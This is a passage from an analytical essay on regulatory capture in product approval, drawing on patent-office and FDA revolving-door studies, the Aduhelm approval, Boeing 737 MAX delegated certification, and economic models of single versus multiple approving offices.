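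The most detailed evidence comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. Patent examination resembles product approval because an official reads an application and decides how much to allow, although a patent gives an inventor the right to exclude others from using an invention, not permission to sell it. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked just over a million decisions to the examiners who made them and to the firms that later hired some of those examiners. Nearly all of these employers were law firms that file applications for inventors.

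The setting suits the question well. The office assigns applications more or less at random within each specialist unit, so an examiner cannot easily pick out strong applications from a favoured firm. Supervisors must approve examiners' decisions, but they are busy and usually do so with little scrutiny. The pay gap is also wide, since an examiner earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000 after two years, while a new patent attorney can earn as much as $160,000.

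Patent examiners who later left for private practice granted 12.6 to 17.6 per cent more patents to the firms that hired them. The difference was 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points, in a sample where 63 per cent of applications succeeded. The examiners also required these firms to narrow their claims less, and the claims define what a patent covers. Review normally adds about 65 words of qualification to the shortest independent claim, but the increase was 11.5 to 13.9 words smaller for future employers.

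These figures alone would not establish that examiners were courting employers, but three other findings support that explanation. Later patents cited the favoured ones 21 to 27 per cent less often, which suggests that the favoured patents were weaker, not that the hiring firms had filed better applications. The same examiners also had grant rates 6.2 to 11 per cent higher for other firms in the future employer's postal area. A liking for one particular firm would not explain this, but one would expect it of people who did not yet know which firm would have a vacancy. The favouritism was also greater when private job growth was strong, averaging 16 percentage points in those years and 7.4 in weak years.

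Tabakovic and Wollmann also looked at where examiners had studied, because people often seek work near their old college. Examiners who later left the patent office had granted more patents to firms in that area. Those who stayed showed no such pattern, so loyalty to the area is unlikely to explain it.

None of this requires an explicit deal, since an examiner may just avoid annoying someone who might soon read their job application. The results are strong evidence for the first channel, but they may overstate the danger in drug review, because a single, lightly supervised junior examiner decides most patents, while several specialists examine a drug application and a senior official signs the decision.

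The study also found, in the leavers' favour, that the patents they granted received 6 to 9 per cent more citations overall than those granted by their colleagues. Tabakovic and Wollmann are reluctant to read much into this, but the people most tempted by private practice may also have been good examiners when no prospective employer was involved.

### Where drug reviewers go

Evidence on the FDA is thinner. In 2016 Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad, two doctors at Oregon Health & Science University, published a research letter in *The BMJ* on 55 FDA reviewers of drugs for cancer and blood diseases. They traced the reviewers' careers through LinkedIn, the medical database PubMed and other public sources. According to KFF Health News' *When Drug Reviewers Leave The FDA, They Often Work For Pharma*, 26 of the 55 left the agency, and 15 of those 26 (27 per cent of the whole group) later worked or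 consulted for the drug industry.

According to Mezher's *FDA and the Public Interest* (2016), Bien and Prasad wrote that their findings raised questions about whether regulators always act in the public interest. The Scientist's *Q&A* notes that they found no impropriety, but their study could hardly have found any, because it recorded where reviewers went without comparing the decisions of those who left with those of reviewers who stayed. A cancer specialist who knows how to test drugs also has few natural employers outside the FDA and the drug industry. An earlier investigation by the journal *Science*, cited in *FDA's Revolving Door*, found that 11 of 16 medical examiners who had left the FDA joined companies they had regulated, but it has the same limitation.

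*The FDA Revolving Door* (Yang, 2023), a doctoral dissertation, compared the decisions of 724 reviewers across 1,121 drug applications from 2009 to 2019. About a fifth of the reviewers, 142, left for drug companies that had submitted applications in that period. These reviewers were no more likely than their colleagues to approve an application directly, but the drugs they cleared had more reports of harm after reaching the market.

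Yang linked the weaker drugs to leavers in supervisory posts, while junior leavers spent longer on their reviews. Yang's explanation is that each group was showing prospective employers what it could offer, since a supervisor has the authority to go easy on an application and a junior reviewer has the time to show diligence. The measures are rough, because reports of harm also depend on how many patients take a drug and how ill they are, and a long review may be slow rather than careful. Still, the dissertation is better evidence than a count of where leavers went, and it suggests that the prospect of a job can make one reviewer more lenient and another more diligent.

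### When strictness pays

Employers may prefer a strict official to a lenient one. A bank that has to satisfy its regulator needs someone who knows the rules, and a tough inspector has shown that knowledge in public. Tabakovic and Wollmann cite research by deHaan and colleagues, which found that law firms defending companies against the Securities and Exchange Commission tend to hire the harsher prosecutors. On this view, the revolving door rewards competence and gives ambitious officials a reason to be strict.

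A related but less flattering account, the "regulatory schooling" hypothesis, holds that officials have a reason to favour complex rules because they learn them on the job and can later sell that knowledge. The public would then suffer from needlessly complex regulation, rather than the lax regulation people usually fear.

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, tested this hypothesis against the usual suspicion that regulators trade leniency for jobs. They collected about 34,000 career histories of current and former American bank regulators from a professional networking site. They compared movements in and out of regulation with the number of severe enforcement actions, such as cease-and-desist orders, in each state and year. If banks rewarded leniency with jobs, fewer regulators should have moved to the private sector when enforcement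 was heavy. If enforcement experience was valuable in itself, more people should have entered regulation at those times to gain it, and more regulators should have left for private jobs that rewarded it.

Both flows rose with enforcement, although departures rose much less than arrivals. That fits schooling better than a trade of favours. But a simpler explanation is that banks under orders from a regulator need staff who can help them comply, whatever those staff did while in office. Lucca and colleagues call their evidence somewhat naïve and concede that it cannot rule out favouritism in individual cases. A state's total number of orders could be high even if one of its examiners had spared a future employer.

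The patent and banking studies are compatible, because an official can build a reputation for toughness and still be lenient with the one firm that is hiring. The patent study is stronger evidence of favouritism because it compares the same examiner's treatment of different firms, but the banking study is a good reason not to assume that every official with prospects of a private-sector job will be lenient.

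### The approval of Aduhelm

Joint work between officials and applicants can bias a decision even when nobody is looking for a job. The best-documented example is aducanumab, an antibody against Alzheimer's disease that the American company Biogen sold as Aduhelm. The drug clears amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in patients' brains. *The High Price of Aduhelm’s Approval* (2022), a report by the staff of the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and on Energy and Commerce, reconstructs the approval from more than 500,000 pages of documents.

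In March 2019 Biogen stopped two large trials because an independent committee had concluded that they were unlikely to succeed. Two months later Billy Dunn, who ran the FDA's Office of Neuroscience, talked to Biogen's head of research at a conference in Philadelphia. After hearing the company's latest findings, Dunn suggested a formal meeting. The two sides met in June and agreed to analyse the data together. The FDA described the data as "incomplete, complicated, and partially discordant", though Dunn thought one of the trials might be "a home run".

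Over the following year, FDA staff and Biogen had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges. The FDA's statisticians took part at first, and one of them concluded in September 2019 that the evidence of effectiveness was insufficient. After the statisticians raised concerns, the group stopped inviting them. Biogen completed its application in July 2020.

The FDA and Biogen then wrote a joint briefing document for the agency's outside advisers. The FDA had used such documents only nine times before, all for cancer drugs, and its cancer office first made sure that its own reviewers agreed. This time the reviewers did not agree, and the statisticians received the draft two or three days before their comments were due. The FDA also asked Biogen to move a paragraph that the agency had written for its own section into the company's section.

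The advisory committee met on 6 November 2020, and none of its 11 members recommended approval. An internal FDA council also gave unfavourable feedback in April 2021. The agency then changed the legal basis of the application to accelerated approval, which allows it to clear a drug for a serious condition based on its effect on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The company must confirm the benefit in a later trial. For Aduhelm, the surrogate was the removal of amyloid.

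Dunn had told the advisers in November that the FDA was not using amyloid in this way, and the agency's 2018 guidance said there was no sufficiently reliable evidence for doing so. The FDA did not put the new question to the advisers. The head of biostatistics dissented, but the agency's other leaders supported approval, which the FDA announced on 7 June 2021. Biogen had until August 2029 to complete the confirmatory trial.

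The label covered everyone with Alzheimer's disease, although the trials had enrolled only people at an early stage. The FDA had proposed this broad wording. Biogen's staff worried it would damage the company's credibility, but the company had "NO plan to push back". The agency narrowed the wording a month later, after an outcry. Three advisers resigned in protest, and several large hospitals declined to offer the drug.

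The FDA defended both the decision and the contacts. It said that data from two other amyloid drugs, some of which had not been available to the advisers in November, supported the new surrogate. Its internal review of May 2021 found that the early collaboration had "exceeded the norm in some respects" but was appropriate for a disease with so few treatments. It also found the joint briefing document inappropriate, given the disagreement among reviewers. The House committees found that the agency had broken with its own guidance and kept poor records. According to Axios' *Congressional probe faults FDA on Biogen Alzheimer's drug approval* (2022), the FDA replied, "It is the agency's job to frequently interact with companies." It added that it had begun to make changes. Biogen stood by the integrity of its actions.

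The drug failed commercially. Biogen launched it at $56,000 a year and later halved the price. Sales in 2021 were only $3 million. In April 2022 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, limited coverage to patients in approved studies. Biogen announced in January 2024 that it would stop selling Aduhelm and end the confirmatory trial. It said it was doing this to shift resources to other Alzheimer's treatments.

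If this was regulatory capture, it looks like a mixture of the second and third channels, because the officials had invested a year in a promising drug and seem to have stopped judging it as outsiders would. Biogen did try to influence the agency, and its internal documents describe a "high-touch engagement strategy with regulators". But the FDA suggested the formal meeting and proposed a wider label than the company's own staff thought wise, and none of the committees' main findings concerned a promised job.

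It is also uncertain whether the FDA was wrong to bet on amyloid. In September 2022 Biogen and its partner Eisai reported that lecanemab, another antibody against amyloid, had slowed decline in a trial of 1,795 people. Two months later Roche's gantenerumab, which also targets amyloid, failed in two trials. Neither result establishes whether Aduhelm works, and Biogen ended the trial that might have settled the question. The evidence against the FDA's process is much stronger than the evidence that its decision harmed patients.

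### Cooling-off periods

The usual remedy for the revolving door is a cooling-off period, which bars former officials from certain work for a set time. Many such rules restrict only lobbying. According to BMJ Group's *Practice highlights “critical loophole” in the revolving door*, FDA ethics staff told two officials who had worked on covid-19 vaccines and were leaving for the vaccine maker Moderna that they could still influence the agency indirectly. A former reviewer who is barred from contacting the agency can, for example, coach a colleague who is allowed to. A lobbying ban also does little to prevent the leniency before departure that the patent study found.

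A ban on taking industry jobs would go further, but a short one might not change much. Suppose a reviewer could earn $150,000 a year more in industry and expects to work ten more years. A one-year ban removes $150,000 from a gain of $1.5 million, leaving nine-tenths of the gain. The effect would be larger if companies wanted only recent knowledge and lost interest in the reviewer after a year.

A narrow ban, covering only applications from an official's eventual employer, would also miss part of the problem, because patent examiners favoured firms that merely might have hired them. For a senior official, a ban on joining any applicant amounts to a ban on joining the industry. Patrizia Cavazzoni, for example, supported Aduhelm's approval while directing the FDA's drug centre, where every maker of prescription drugs was a potential applicant. She left in January 2025 and returned to industry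 a month later, according to BioSpace's *FDA Job Cuts, Key Departures Bring ‘Revolving Door’ Debate Front and Center*. Her move is not evidence that she had favoured anyone.

Long or broad bans on moving to industry would deprive the public of expertise. Drug companies can pay FDA staff twice what the agency does, by one former drug-centre director's account, and some specialists may accept the agency's lower salary only because the job leads to a better-paid one. Bank regulators already struggle to keep people. Lucca and colleagues found that 88 per cent of those who started in 1988 stayed at least three years, compared with 64 per cent of those who started two decades later, and that the best educated left soonest. Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight* reports their warning that limits on movement could make this worse. Yang found that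 companies that hired junior FDA reviewers went on to produce better drugs, a benefit that a general ban would remove.

Agencies also recruit from industry, for much the same reasons. Bloomberg Law's *RFK Jr. Taps Drug Chief From Revolving Door He Vowed to Close* (2025) reports that in July 2025 the FDA chose George Tidmarsh, an experienced pharmaceutical executive, to run its drug centre, although health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had promised to close the revolving door.

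The restrictions easiest to defend would be those on the officials who make the decisions. At the FDA, that would mean supervisors, the group in which Yang found leniency. At the patent office, it would mean junior examiners, who largely decide alone. Having a second examiner review a random sample of grants there might do more than a ban and deter fewer recruits.

### Records of contact

Job restrictions would have done little about Aduhelm, where the problem was how closely the FDA and Biogen worked together. The House committees asked the FDA to record all substantive contacts with companies. Under an FDA guide, project managers were already supposed to document "substantive" calls, but the guide did not define the word. Biogen took the minutes at many working-group meetings and emailed them to the agency. At least 66 calls and email exchanges had no official record, and the FDA could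 not say how many contacts there had been in total.

Keeping better records would burden an agency far less than losing experienced staff. If officials wrote a few lines after each call, a supervisor could notice when one application was taking up an unusual amount of attention. Such notes, like a lobbying log, could make people less frank, but recording only the subject and the advice given would limit that risk.

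A log of outside contacts would still not have recorded the exclusion of the statisticians, the most worrying event in the case, because it happened inside the agency. The FDA's internal review addressed the problem more directly. It recommended using joint briefing documents only when the agency's reviewers agree, and involving senior officials earlier when they do not. The agency could also require a written answer to any formal dissent, and send an application back to its advisers whenever the legal basis for approval changes. A second meeting on Aduhelm might have delayed the decision by some months, which would have hurt people with early Alzheimer's disease if the drug worked, but it would also have let the advisers question the amyloid evidence before the FDA relied on it.

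## Reliance on applicants for tests and expertise

Even a reviewer who wants nothing from the industry depends on the applicant for most of the evidence. The company designs the product, pays for the tests and writes up the results, and an approval office seldom has the money to repeat the tests. An applicant can therefore influence an honest reviewer by choosing which tests to run, keeping results secret, or sending more material than the office can review.

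### Choosing, hiding and piling up evidence

Suppose a worthless drug has a 5 per cent chance of passing a trial by luck. A company that runs ten trials and submits only the best has a 40 per cent chance of showing the regulator a success. The FDA guards against this by requiring companies to submit everything they know about a drug, but even a complete file contains only the tests that someone chose to run. A company can report every result accurately and still make its drug look better than it is by excluding the frailest patients, ending follow-up after six months or comparing the drug with a weak rival.

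Companies can also withhold results from the public as trade secrets. The approval office normally sees this material, but rival firms, academics and campaigners do not, so the office loses the help of the people most likely to notice a mistake. Critics of India's Bt cotton could not see the data on its insecticidal protein for this reason.

Even when an agency has access to all the information, a company can gain control over its decisions by submitting too much to review. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner described this "information capture" in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010), which covers American rulemaking, chiefly at the Environmental Protection Agency. An agency must consider every comment it receives, yet the law sets no limit on length, whereas appeal courts restrict the pages and even the font size of a brief. A rich company therefore has a strong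 incentive to send more letters, memoranda and technical appendices. Each one makes the case more expensive to follow, and groups with little money drop out, sometimes halfway through. The agency then faces a lopsided record and a credible threat of a lawsuit from the one party still taking part.

Wagner argues that this can happen to officials who are determined to resist, and even when no company intends it. Carpenter and Moss would not count the unintended version as capture, because their definition requires deliberate action by the industry. It could do just as much damage, though, and a government can address it without proving bad faith. Wagner's proposals include expert panels to balance the dominant group, and courts that defer more readily to an agency when a wide range of interests has taken part.

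Unlike in rulemaking, an office reviewing a product can refuse an incomplete application, which gives the applicant some reason to be orderly. But product approval also often lacks an opponent who could drop out, because the applicant may be the only outsider involved from start to finish.

### Delegated certification

In aviation, the applicant's own employees make many of the decisions. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve every new aircraft design in the United States, but the law allows it to delegate part of the work to qualified people outside the agency. It has done so for more than 50 years, and aviation authorities in other countries do the same. The fullest account of how this worked at Boeing is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure after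 two of the planes crashed.

Under the older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers, many of them company employees, who dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. In 2005 it created the Organization Designation Authorization, under which it authorises a whole company, and experienced companies pick the employees who act for the FAA. Boeing had about 1,500 of these "authorized representatives", whom it paid and supervised. Its managers and advisers handled much of their communication with the agency. This arrangement spared FAA engineers many routine questions, but an international panel commissioned by the FAA found that it also hindered the free communication of concerns. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 staff, of whom only 24 were engineers, so there were more than 60 representatives per engineer.

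Industry wanted the FAA to delegate more. A 2012 law required the agency to work with companies on problems with certification, and it set up a committee co-chaired by an FAA manager and a Boeing employee who worked on the company's delegation programme. The FAA used the committee's recommendations to expand delegation, and later reorganised its certification service to make decisions faster and more predictable. In 2015 industry representatives were still asking for more delegation, while union officials objected that the FAA had too few inspectors and engineers to oversee its existing delegates. In February 2017 the unions warned the FAA that audits after certification were unlikely to catch an unsafe design.

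The FAA meant to delegate familiar, low-risk items and to keep anything new or critical to safety. On the 737 MAX, it delegated 28 of 87 tasks in 2013. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91.

### The flight-control software of the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX was the latest version of an airliner that the FAA first certified in 1967, and Boeing was under heavy pressure to compete with a new Airbus. Its larger engines, mounted in a different position, made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

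Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without training in a simulator. A conspicuous new system threatened that goal. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing's staff knew several things that key FAA officials did not know when the agency approved the aircraft:

- In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing recorded the test in its internal documents for years but did not tell the FAA, and no rule specifically required it to.
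- In June 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, "speed trim". Their minutes warned that calling it new could mean "a greater certification and training impact". An authorized representative approved the plan.
- In 2015 a representative asked whether the failure of a single sensor could set off MCAS, and in 2016 a representative questioned what would happen if it activated repeatedly. Neither concern reached the FAA.
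- In March 2016 Boeing made MCAS more powerful. It could now act at low speeds and move the horizontal stabilizer, the part of the tail that tips the nose up or down, by 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether the Boeing pilot who had asked knew either.

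The FAA also gave up chances to learn more about MCAS. It had originally kept the authority to approve two safety analyses that covered the system, but it delegated approval of the first to Boeing in December 2016. In January 2017 it rejected the second because some information needed correcting, and at the same time delegated approval of the corrected version to Boeing.

The certification produced 88 "issue papers" on features of the aircraft, but none specifically on MCAS. The international panel found that information about the software had reached disconnected groups in fragments, so FAA staff could hardly see how it affected the aircraft as a whole. This resembles Wagner's information capture, except that the crucial facts were missing as well as hard to find.

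The FAA approved the 737 MAX on 8 March 2017. On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The plane crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019 after another false sensor reading, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the model three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

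### Whether the FAA was captured

In their report, the committee's staff called the FAA's poor oversight "the pernicious result of regulatory capture". Republican members dismissed the report as "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Boeing replied that it had repeatedly told the FAA about MCAS by name and described it as new. The staff accept that some of Boeing's communications did so, and that not every failure to disclose they criticised broke a rule.

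Much of their evidence concerns what Boeing knew and the FAA did not, which is a different problem from capture. Officials who had never heard of the ten-second test were not favouring the company when they failed to act on it. The evidence of capture is stronger where the FAA had the facts. Its managers overruled their own specialists on the MAX's rudder cables and on lightning protection for the Boeing 787. The FAA also exempted the MAX from having a modern crew-alerting system, after Boeing argued that fitting one was impractical and too expensive. In an FAA survey that ended in 2020, 56 per cent of respondents in the certification service thought that external pressure interfered with safety decisions. But only a quarter of the staff in the wider safety organisation replied, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to do so.

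By Carpenter and Moss's test, the crashes are strong evidence of harm to the public, and the 2013 minutes are strong evidence that some Boeing employees set out to limit scrutiny. It is harder to show that the industry's campaign caused the wider growth of delegation. The FAA was short of engineers and Congress had told it to reform certification, so it might have delegated more anyway, though companies may well have influenced Congress too.

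### The law of 2020 and the return of Boeing's powers

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can operate critical flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve the people a manufacturer chooses to act on the agency's behalf, and managers who interfere with them risk a fine. Before delegating work on a critical design feature, the agency must check the assumptions about how pilots will react. These provisions closely match the failures on the MAX. Disclosure still depends on the company's honesty, but Boeing could no longer argue that no rule required it to disclose a system like MCAS.

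The FAA also took back the narrower power to issue airworthiness certificates, which each finished aircraft needs before delivery. It stopped letting Boeing issue them for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, then tried to return the power in 2023. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA had used no objective criteria and, for the 787, had relied on only three inspections, according to the travel blog View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*. In January 2024 a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight, and the FAA limited Boeing's production.

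The FAA was more careful in its next attempt. In May 2025 it renewed Boeing's overall delegation for three years. From 29 September that year, Boeing and government inspectors issued airworthiness certificates for some aircraft in alternating weeks (FAA, 2025). After eight months of data, the FAA (2026) reported that the two had made comparable findings, and on 20 July 2026 it let Boeing issue the certificates for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. FAA inspectors would keep auditing production and spend more time looking for problems earlier in the process. By then the FAA had raised the monthly limit on 737 MAX production from 38 to 47, according to the Associated Press' *FAA will allow Boeing to resume certifying its planes are airworthy* (2026).

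Alternating weeks gave the FAA a direct comparison, which is a clear improvement on three inspections. The test was still fairly undemanding, because Boeing's staff knew that the agency was comparing them with its own inspectors, and the findings would also have matched if both groups had missed the same defects. The FAA gave no figures in its announcement. As the trade magazine Airways explains, the restored power covers only the sign-off of individual aircraft, not the approval of a design, and the fault in MCAS was in its design.

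### Terms on which delegation can work

One argument for delegation is that the FAA has far fewer engineers than Boeing. View from the Wing puts the FAA's certification engineers at roughly 400 and Boeing's engineers at 40,000 or more, a gap that no likely budget would close. Boeing's engineers also know its aircraft better than any outsider could. The problem extends beyond aviation. Dickinson cites the view that agencies turn to industry experts on emerging technologies partly because they lack the expertise themselves.

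Flying also became remarkably safe under delegation. Between 2010 and 2018, U.S. airlines had one passenger death while making more than ten million flights a year. This makes it hard to call delegation reckless in itself, but the record somewhat overstates the case for it. Better pilot training or maintenance may explain much of the improvement, and the FAA delegated throughout, so there is no recent period without delegation for comparison. The record also excludes both MAX crashes, which involved foreign airlines.

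The independence of testers paid by applicants depends largely on who can dismiss them. Companies also paid many of the FAA's delegates under the older system, but one engineer who worked under both systems told *The Seattle Times* that delegates used to know they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would. In a 2016 Boeing survey of its representatives, 39 per cent of respondents perceived "undue pressure" and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. A company could keep paying its testers if it needed the agency's consent to dismiss or demote them. The agency would also have to remove bad testers promptly. In one earlier case, the FAA took more than three years to drop an engineer whose work had worried it.

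An agency that can repeat a company's tests has less need to trust the company, even if it repeats only some of them. Suppose it repeats one test in ten, at random, and a company could gain $50 million by hiding a bad result. The company would profit on average from hiding it unless the penalty exceeded $500 million. When Boeing settled 13 FAA enforcement matters in 2015, it paid only $12 million and risked another $24 million if it broke the terms. A crash costs a manufacturer far more than that, which is the best reason to trust manufacturers to run their own tests. But that cost may come years later, and managers have deadlines to meet sooner. Boeing gave the MAX's chief project engineer stock after the plane's first flight for keeping to the schedule.

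Repeating a test also requires equipment, staff and enough information to know which test to run. One simulator session might have exposed the danger of MCAS, but nobody at the FAA had been told to look for it. India's agricultural research council had an easier task with Bt cotton, because everyone knew what the dispute was about and the council could grow the crop itself.

Publishing test results lets people chosen by neither the company nor the agency check them. If Boeing had published its tests of MCAS failures, pilots and foreign regulators could have asked why one sensor was enough. Boeing could have kept its code secret, since readers needed to know only what failed, how quickly the pilot reacted and what happened. By Wagner's argument, a few pages on the worst results would be more useful to most outsiders than the whole file.

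## One approving office or several

A company that has completed its tests may still need consent from several authorities, any one of which can hold the product back. Industry usually proposes a "single window" as the solution. This can be a modest reform, in which the applicant files once and every authority still decides for itself, or a drastic one, in which one office decides and the others can only advise.

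### Who loses a veto

India's Department of Biotechnology introduced a single window around 2003, but it covered only applications to the department's own review committee (Damodaran 2005, *Re-Engineering Biosafety Regulations In India*). A company still had to submit its crop to the environment ministry's approval committee afterwards.

A trade group, the Association of Biotechnology Led Enterprises, wanted to go much further. It asked the government to remove the environment ministry's committee from the top of the system and end its independent role in judging human trials of genetically engineered drugs. The committee would instead approve these drugs based on documents from the biotechnology department's committees. It would still have given formal approval, but would have lost most of its means of finding a reason to refuse. Industry complained that the committee strayed beyond biosafety.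 The committee had examined whether Bt cotton was profitable for farmers, and had decided to investigate one company's trial data for a drug.

A veto can also pass from one office to another without a new law. India's 1989 rules let only the environment ministry's committee authorise the experimental release of modified organisms. In 1998 the biotechnology department revised its guidelines so that its own committee could permit limited field trials. A campaign group challenged this in the Supreme Court in January 1999, and the court temporarily halted trials of modified cotton. That September the department amended its guidelines again, giving its committee power over trials of up to 20 acres in total, with no more than one acre in any place, while the 1989 rules stayed the same. Anyone assessing a single-window proposal should check which office would lose its power to refuse.

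Merging paperwork can save a lot of time. India's environment ministry clears development projects through a single online window called PARIVESH. The government reported that average processing time for environmental clearances had fallen from 129 days to about 63, according to Hindustan Times' *India’s report to CBD*. Proposals rose from 425 in fiscal 2021 to 962 in fiscal 2024 and then fell to 629, while approvals remained high throughout. These figures only compare before and after, so other changes in the ministry may explain part of the gain. They also don't show whether officials missed more when working twice as fast.

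### The case for one office

The strongest argument for giving a single office the power to refuse approval comes from the economics of bribery. In *Corruption*, Shleifer and Vishny (1993) considered officials who each control a permit the applicant needs. Each official sets a bribe without regard to how it hurts the other officials' business.

Suppose that approval is worth a different amount to each applicant, with the amounts spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that everyone needs permits from all N offices. If the charges add up to P, a share 1 − P of the applicants will go ahead. An office that charges p then collects p(1 − P). The result follows in three steps:

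1. If an office raises its charge slightly, it gains that amount from each of the 1 − P applicants who still go ahead, but loses p from each one it drives away. It stops raising the charge when the gain and the loss are equal, at p = 1 − P.
2. Every office is in the same position, so P = Np.
3. Substituting gives p = 1 − Np, and therefore p = 1/(N + 1).

One office charges 1/2, and half the applicants go ahead. Four offices charge 1/5 each, or 4/5 in all, and only a fifth of the applicants go ahead. The four together collect less than the one office (0.16 against 0.25) because they drive away so many applicants. The same thing can happen in ordinary markets when customers must assemble a product from parts and a different monopolist sells each part, as Overcoming Bias' *Beware Multi-Monopolies* describes.

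After corrupt offices merge, the single office still turns away half the applicants, whereas an honest one would charge nothing and let them all proceed. Shleifer and Vishny also proposed letting several offices issue the same permit, so that competition drives the bribe towards zero. That suits passports better than new drugs, because a company with a bad drug would look for the most lenient reviewer.

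Delay can play the same role as a bribe. Few drug reviewers demand money, but any office can ask for another three months of study. The office gets a safer file, while the applicant bears the burden and may give up before the other offices have finished. The arithmetic of bribes also applies to delay if officials value extra time roughly as a corrupt official values cash. Delay is worse than bribery in one way, because a bribe at least benefits the person who takes it, while lost months benefit nobody unless the extra study finds something.

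Unlike bribes, delays don't have to add up. Four six-month reviews take two years in sequence but six months if they run at the same time. Damodaran found that India's agencies decided one after another and independently, which led to unnecessary tests. Such a government could save much of the time by running the reviews at the same time and sharing the test results, and every agency could keep its veto.

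At least one field test supports the model. Benjamin Olken and Patrick Barron studied truck drivers in Indonesia who had to pay soldiers, police and weigh-station attendants along their route. Each checkpoint was in effect a separate permit. Researchers posing as drivers' assistants joined 304 trips and recorded over 6,000 illegal payments, which came to about 13 per cent of the cost of a trip and more than the driver's salary, according to Olken's *Corruption Lecture*. The number of checkpoints fell when troops and police withdrew from the province of Aceh. The model predicts that each remaining post would then charge more but that the total would fall, and *The Simple Economics of Extortion* reports evidence consistent with this. It also reports signs of "hold-up", in which officials exploit a driver who has already invested in the journey. The last office in a chain of approvals has similar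 leverage over a company that has already paid for everything the earlier offices required.

An approval office, however, may be the only body looking for a particular danger, so the public could lose protection if it disappears. Olken and Barron did not have to consider this loss, because a checkpoint that exists to collect bribes does no good.

### The case for several offices

Laffont and Tirole's model, described earlier, shows what it costs to keep one official honest. In *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, Laffont and Martimort (1999) found that the government can protect against capture by dividing information and tasks among several officials, even when any of them might collude with the firm. Each official then has less to offer the firm and knows less about what it is worth.

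In the earlier example of the flawed drug trial, silence was worth $50 million to the company, and a fifth of any favour reached the reviewer. Suppose a second office examines the drug's manufacture. If it finds a fault, approval will be narrow in any case, and silence about the trial is worth only $10 million to the company. The trial reviewer doesn't know what the other office has found, so to be sure the company accepts the deal, the reviewer can ask for at most $10 million, of which $2 million reaches the reviewer. Even if the public must give the second official the same incentive, the two incentives total $4 million, compared with $10 million for a single office.

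This depends on officials who play safe. A reckless reviewer might demand the full $50 million and hope that the other office had found nothing, so Laffont and Martimort limit their result to offers that the firm would accept whatever its circumstances. *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators* (Martimort, 1999) found a drawback to separation in a related model. Two regulators left the firm with less profit from its private information than one would, but they also made the outcome less efficient.

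Separate approving offices can help even when nobody is bribed. If the FDA statisticians who doubted Aduhelm had belonged to a separate office whose consent Biogen needed, nobody could have left them out of the decision. But they might also have blocked a useful drug.

### Assumptions that decide between them

Separate offices only add cost in Shleifer and Vishny's model, but in Laffont and Martimort's they hold information that the public needs. The choice between one office and several therefore depends first on whether each office looks for something different. If four offices read the same file for the same danger, three of them mostly add delay. But if one checks for allergies and another for the spread of pollen, a merged office may do one of those jobs badly.

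Communication between the offices has opposite effects in the two models. In one, offices that agree on a joint charge behave like a single office, so bribes no longer pile up. In the other, officials who tell each other what they have found can work out what their silence is worth, and the protection against capture disappears. A government that merges the offices' files but keeps their separate vetoes gets quicker reviews and loses some of that protection.

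Honest offices face a similar trade-off because they make mistakes. Suppose each of four offices stops 10 per cent of good products and 60 per cent of harmful ones. One office alone would let through 40 per cent of the harmful products. If all four must approve a product and their errors are unrelated, only about 3 per cent of the harmful products get through, but about 34 per cent of the good ones are stopped. In practice the errors are related, since all four offices probably rely on the applicant's tests. Extra vetoes therefore stop fewer harmful products than in this example, but also fewer good ones.

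### India's single authority

India spent about a decade trying to create a single approving office. In May 2003 the agriculture ministry appointed a task force under M. S. Swaminathan, the country's best-known crop scientist. Its 2004 report recommended an independent National Biotechnology Regulatory Authority, staffed by professionals, to build public confidence. A second task force, on genetically engineered medicines, recommended a similar body in 2005, according to a Carnegie Endowment analysis. Government advisers thus called for a single authority, as did the industry confederation in its White Paper.

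Campaigners also wanted a new statutory body, but for a different purpose. They asked for public access to trial data, a larger role for state and district committees, and no seat for industry. Damodaran thought both sides could accept a single window if companies, campaigners and consumers all took part. It could then save time on new crops that closely resembled approved ones. This compromise is attractive in principle, but a committee with that membership might well have argued for as long as the separate agencies did.

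Before the government introduced its bill, a minister used an existing political veto to block a crop that experts had recommended. In October 2009 the environment ministry's committee recommended growing Bt brinjal commercially. Bt brinjal is an aubergine with the same kind of insect protection as Bt cotton. In February 2010 the ministry imposed a moratorium, citing a lack of long-term studies of its safety for people and the environment.

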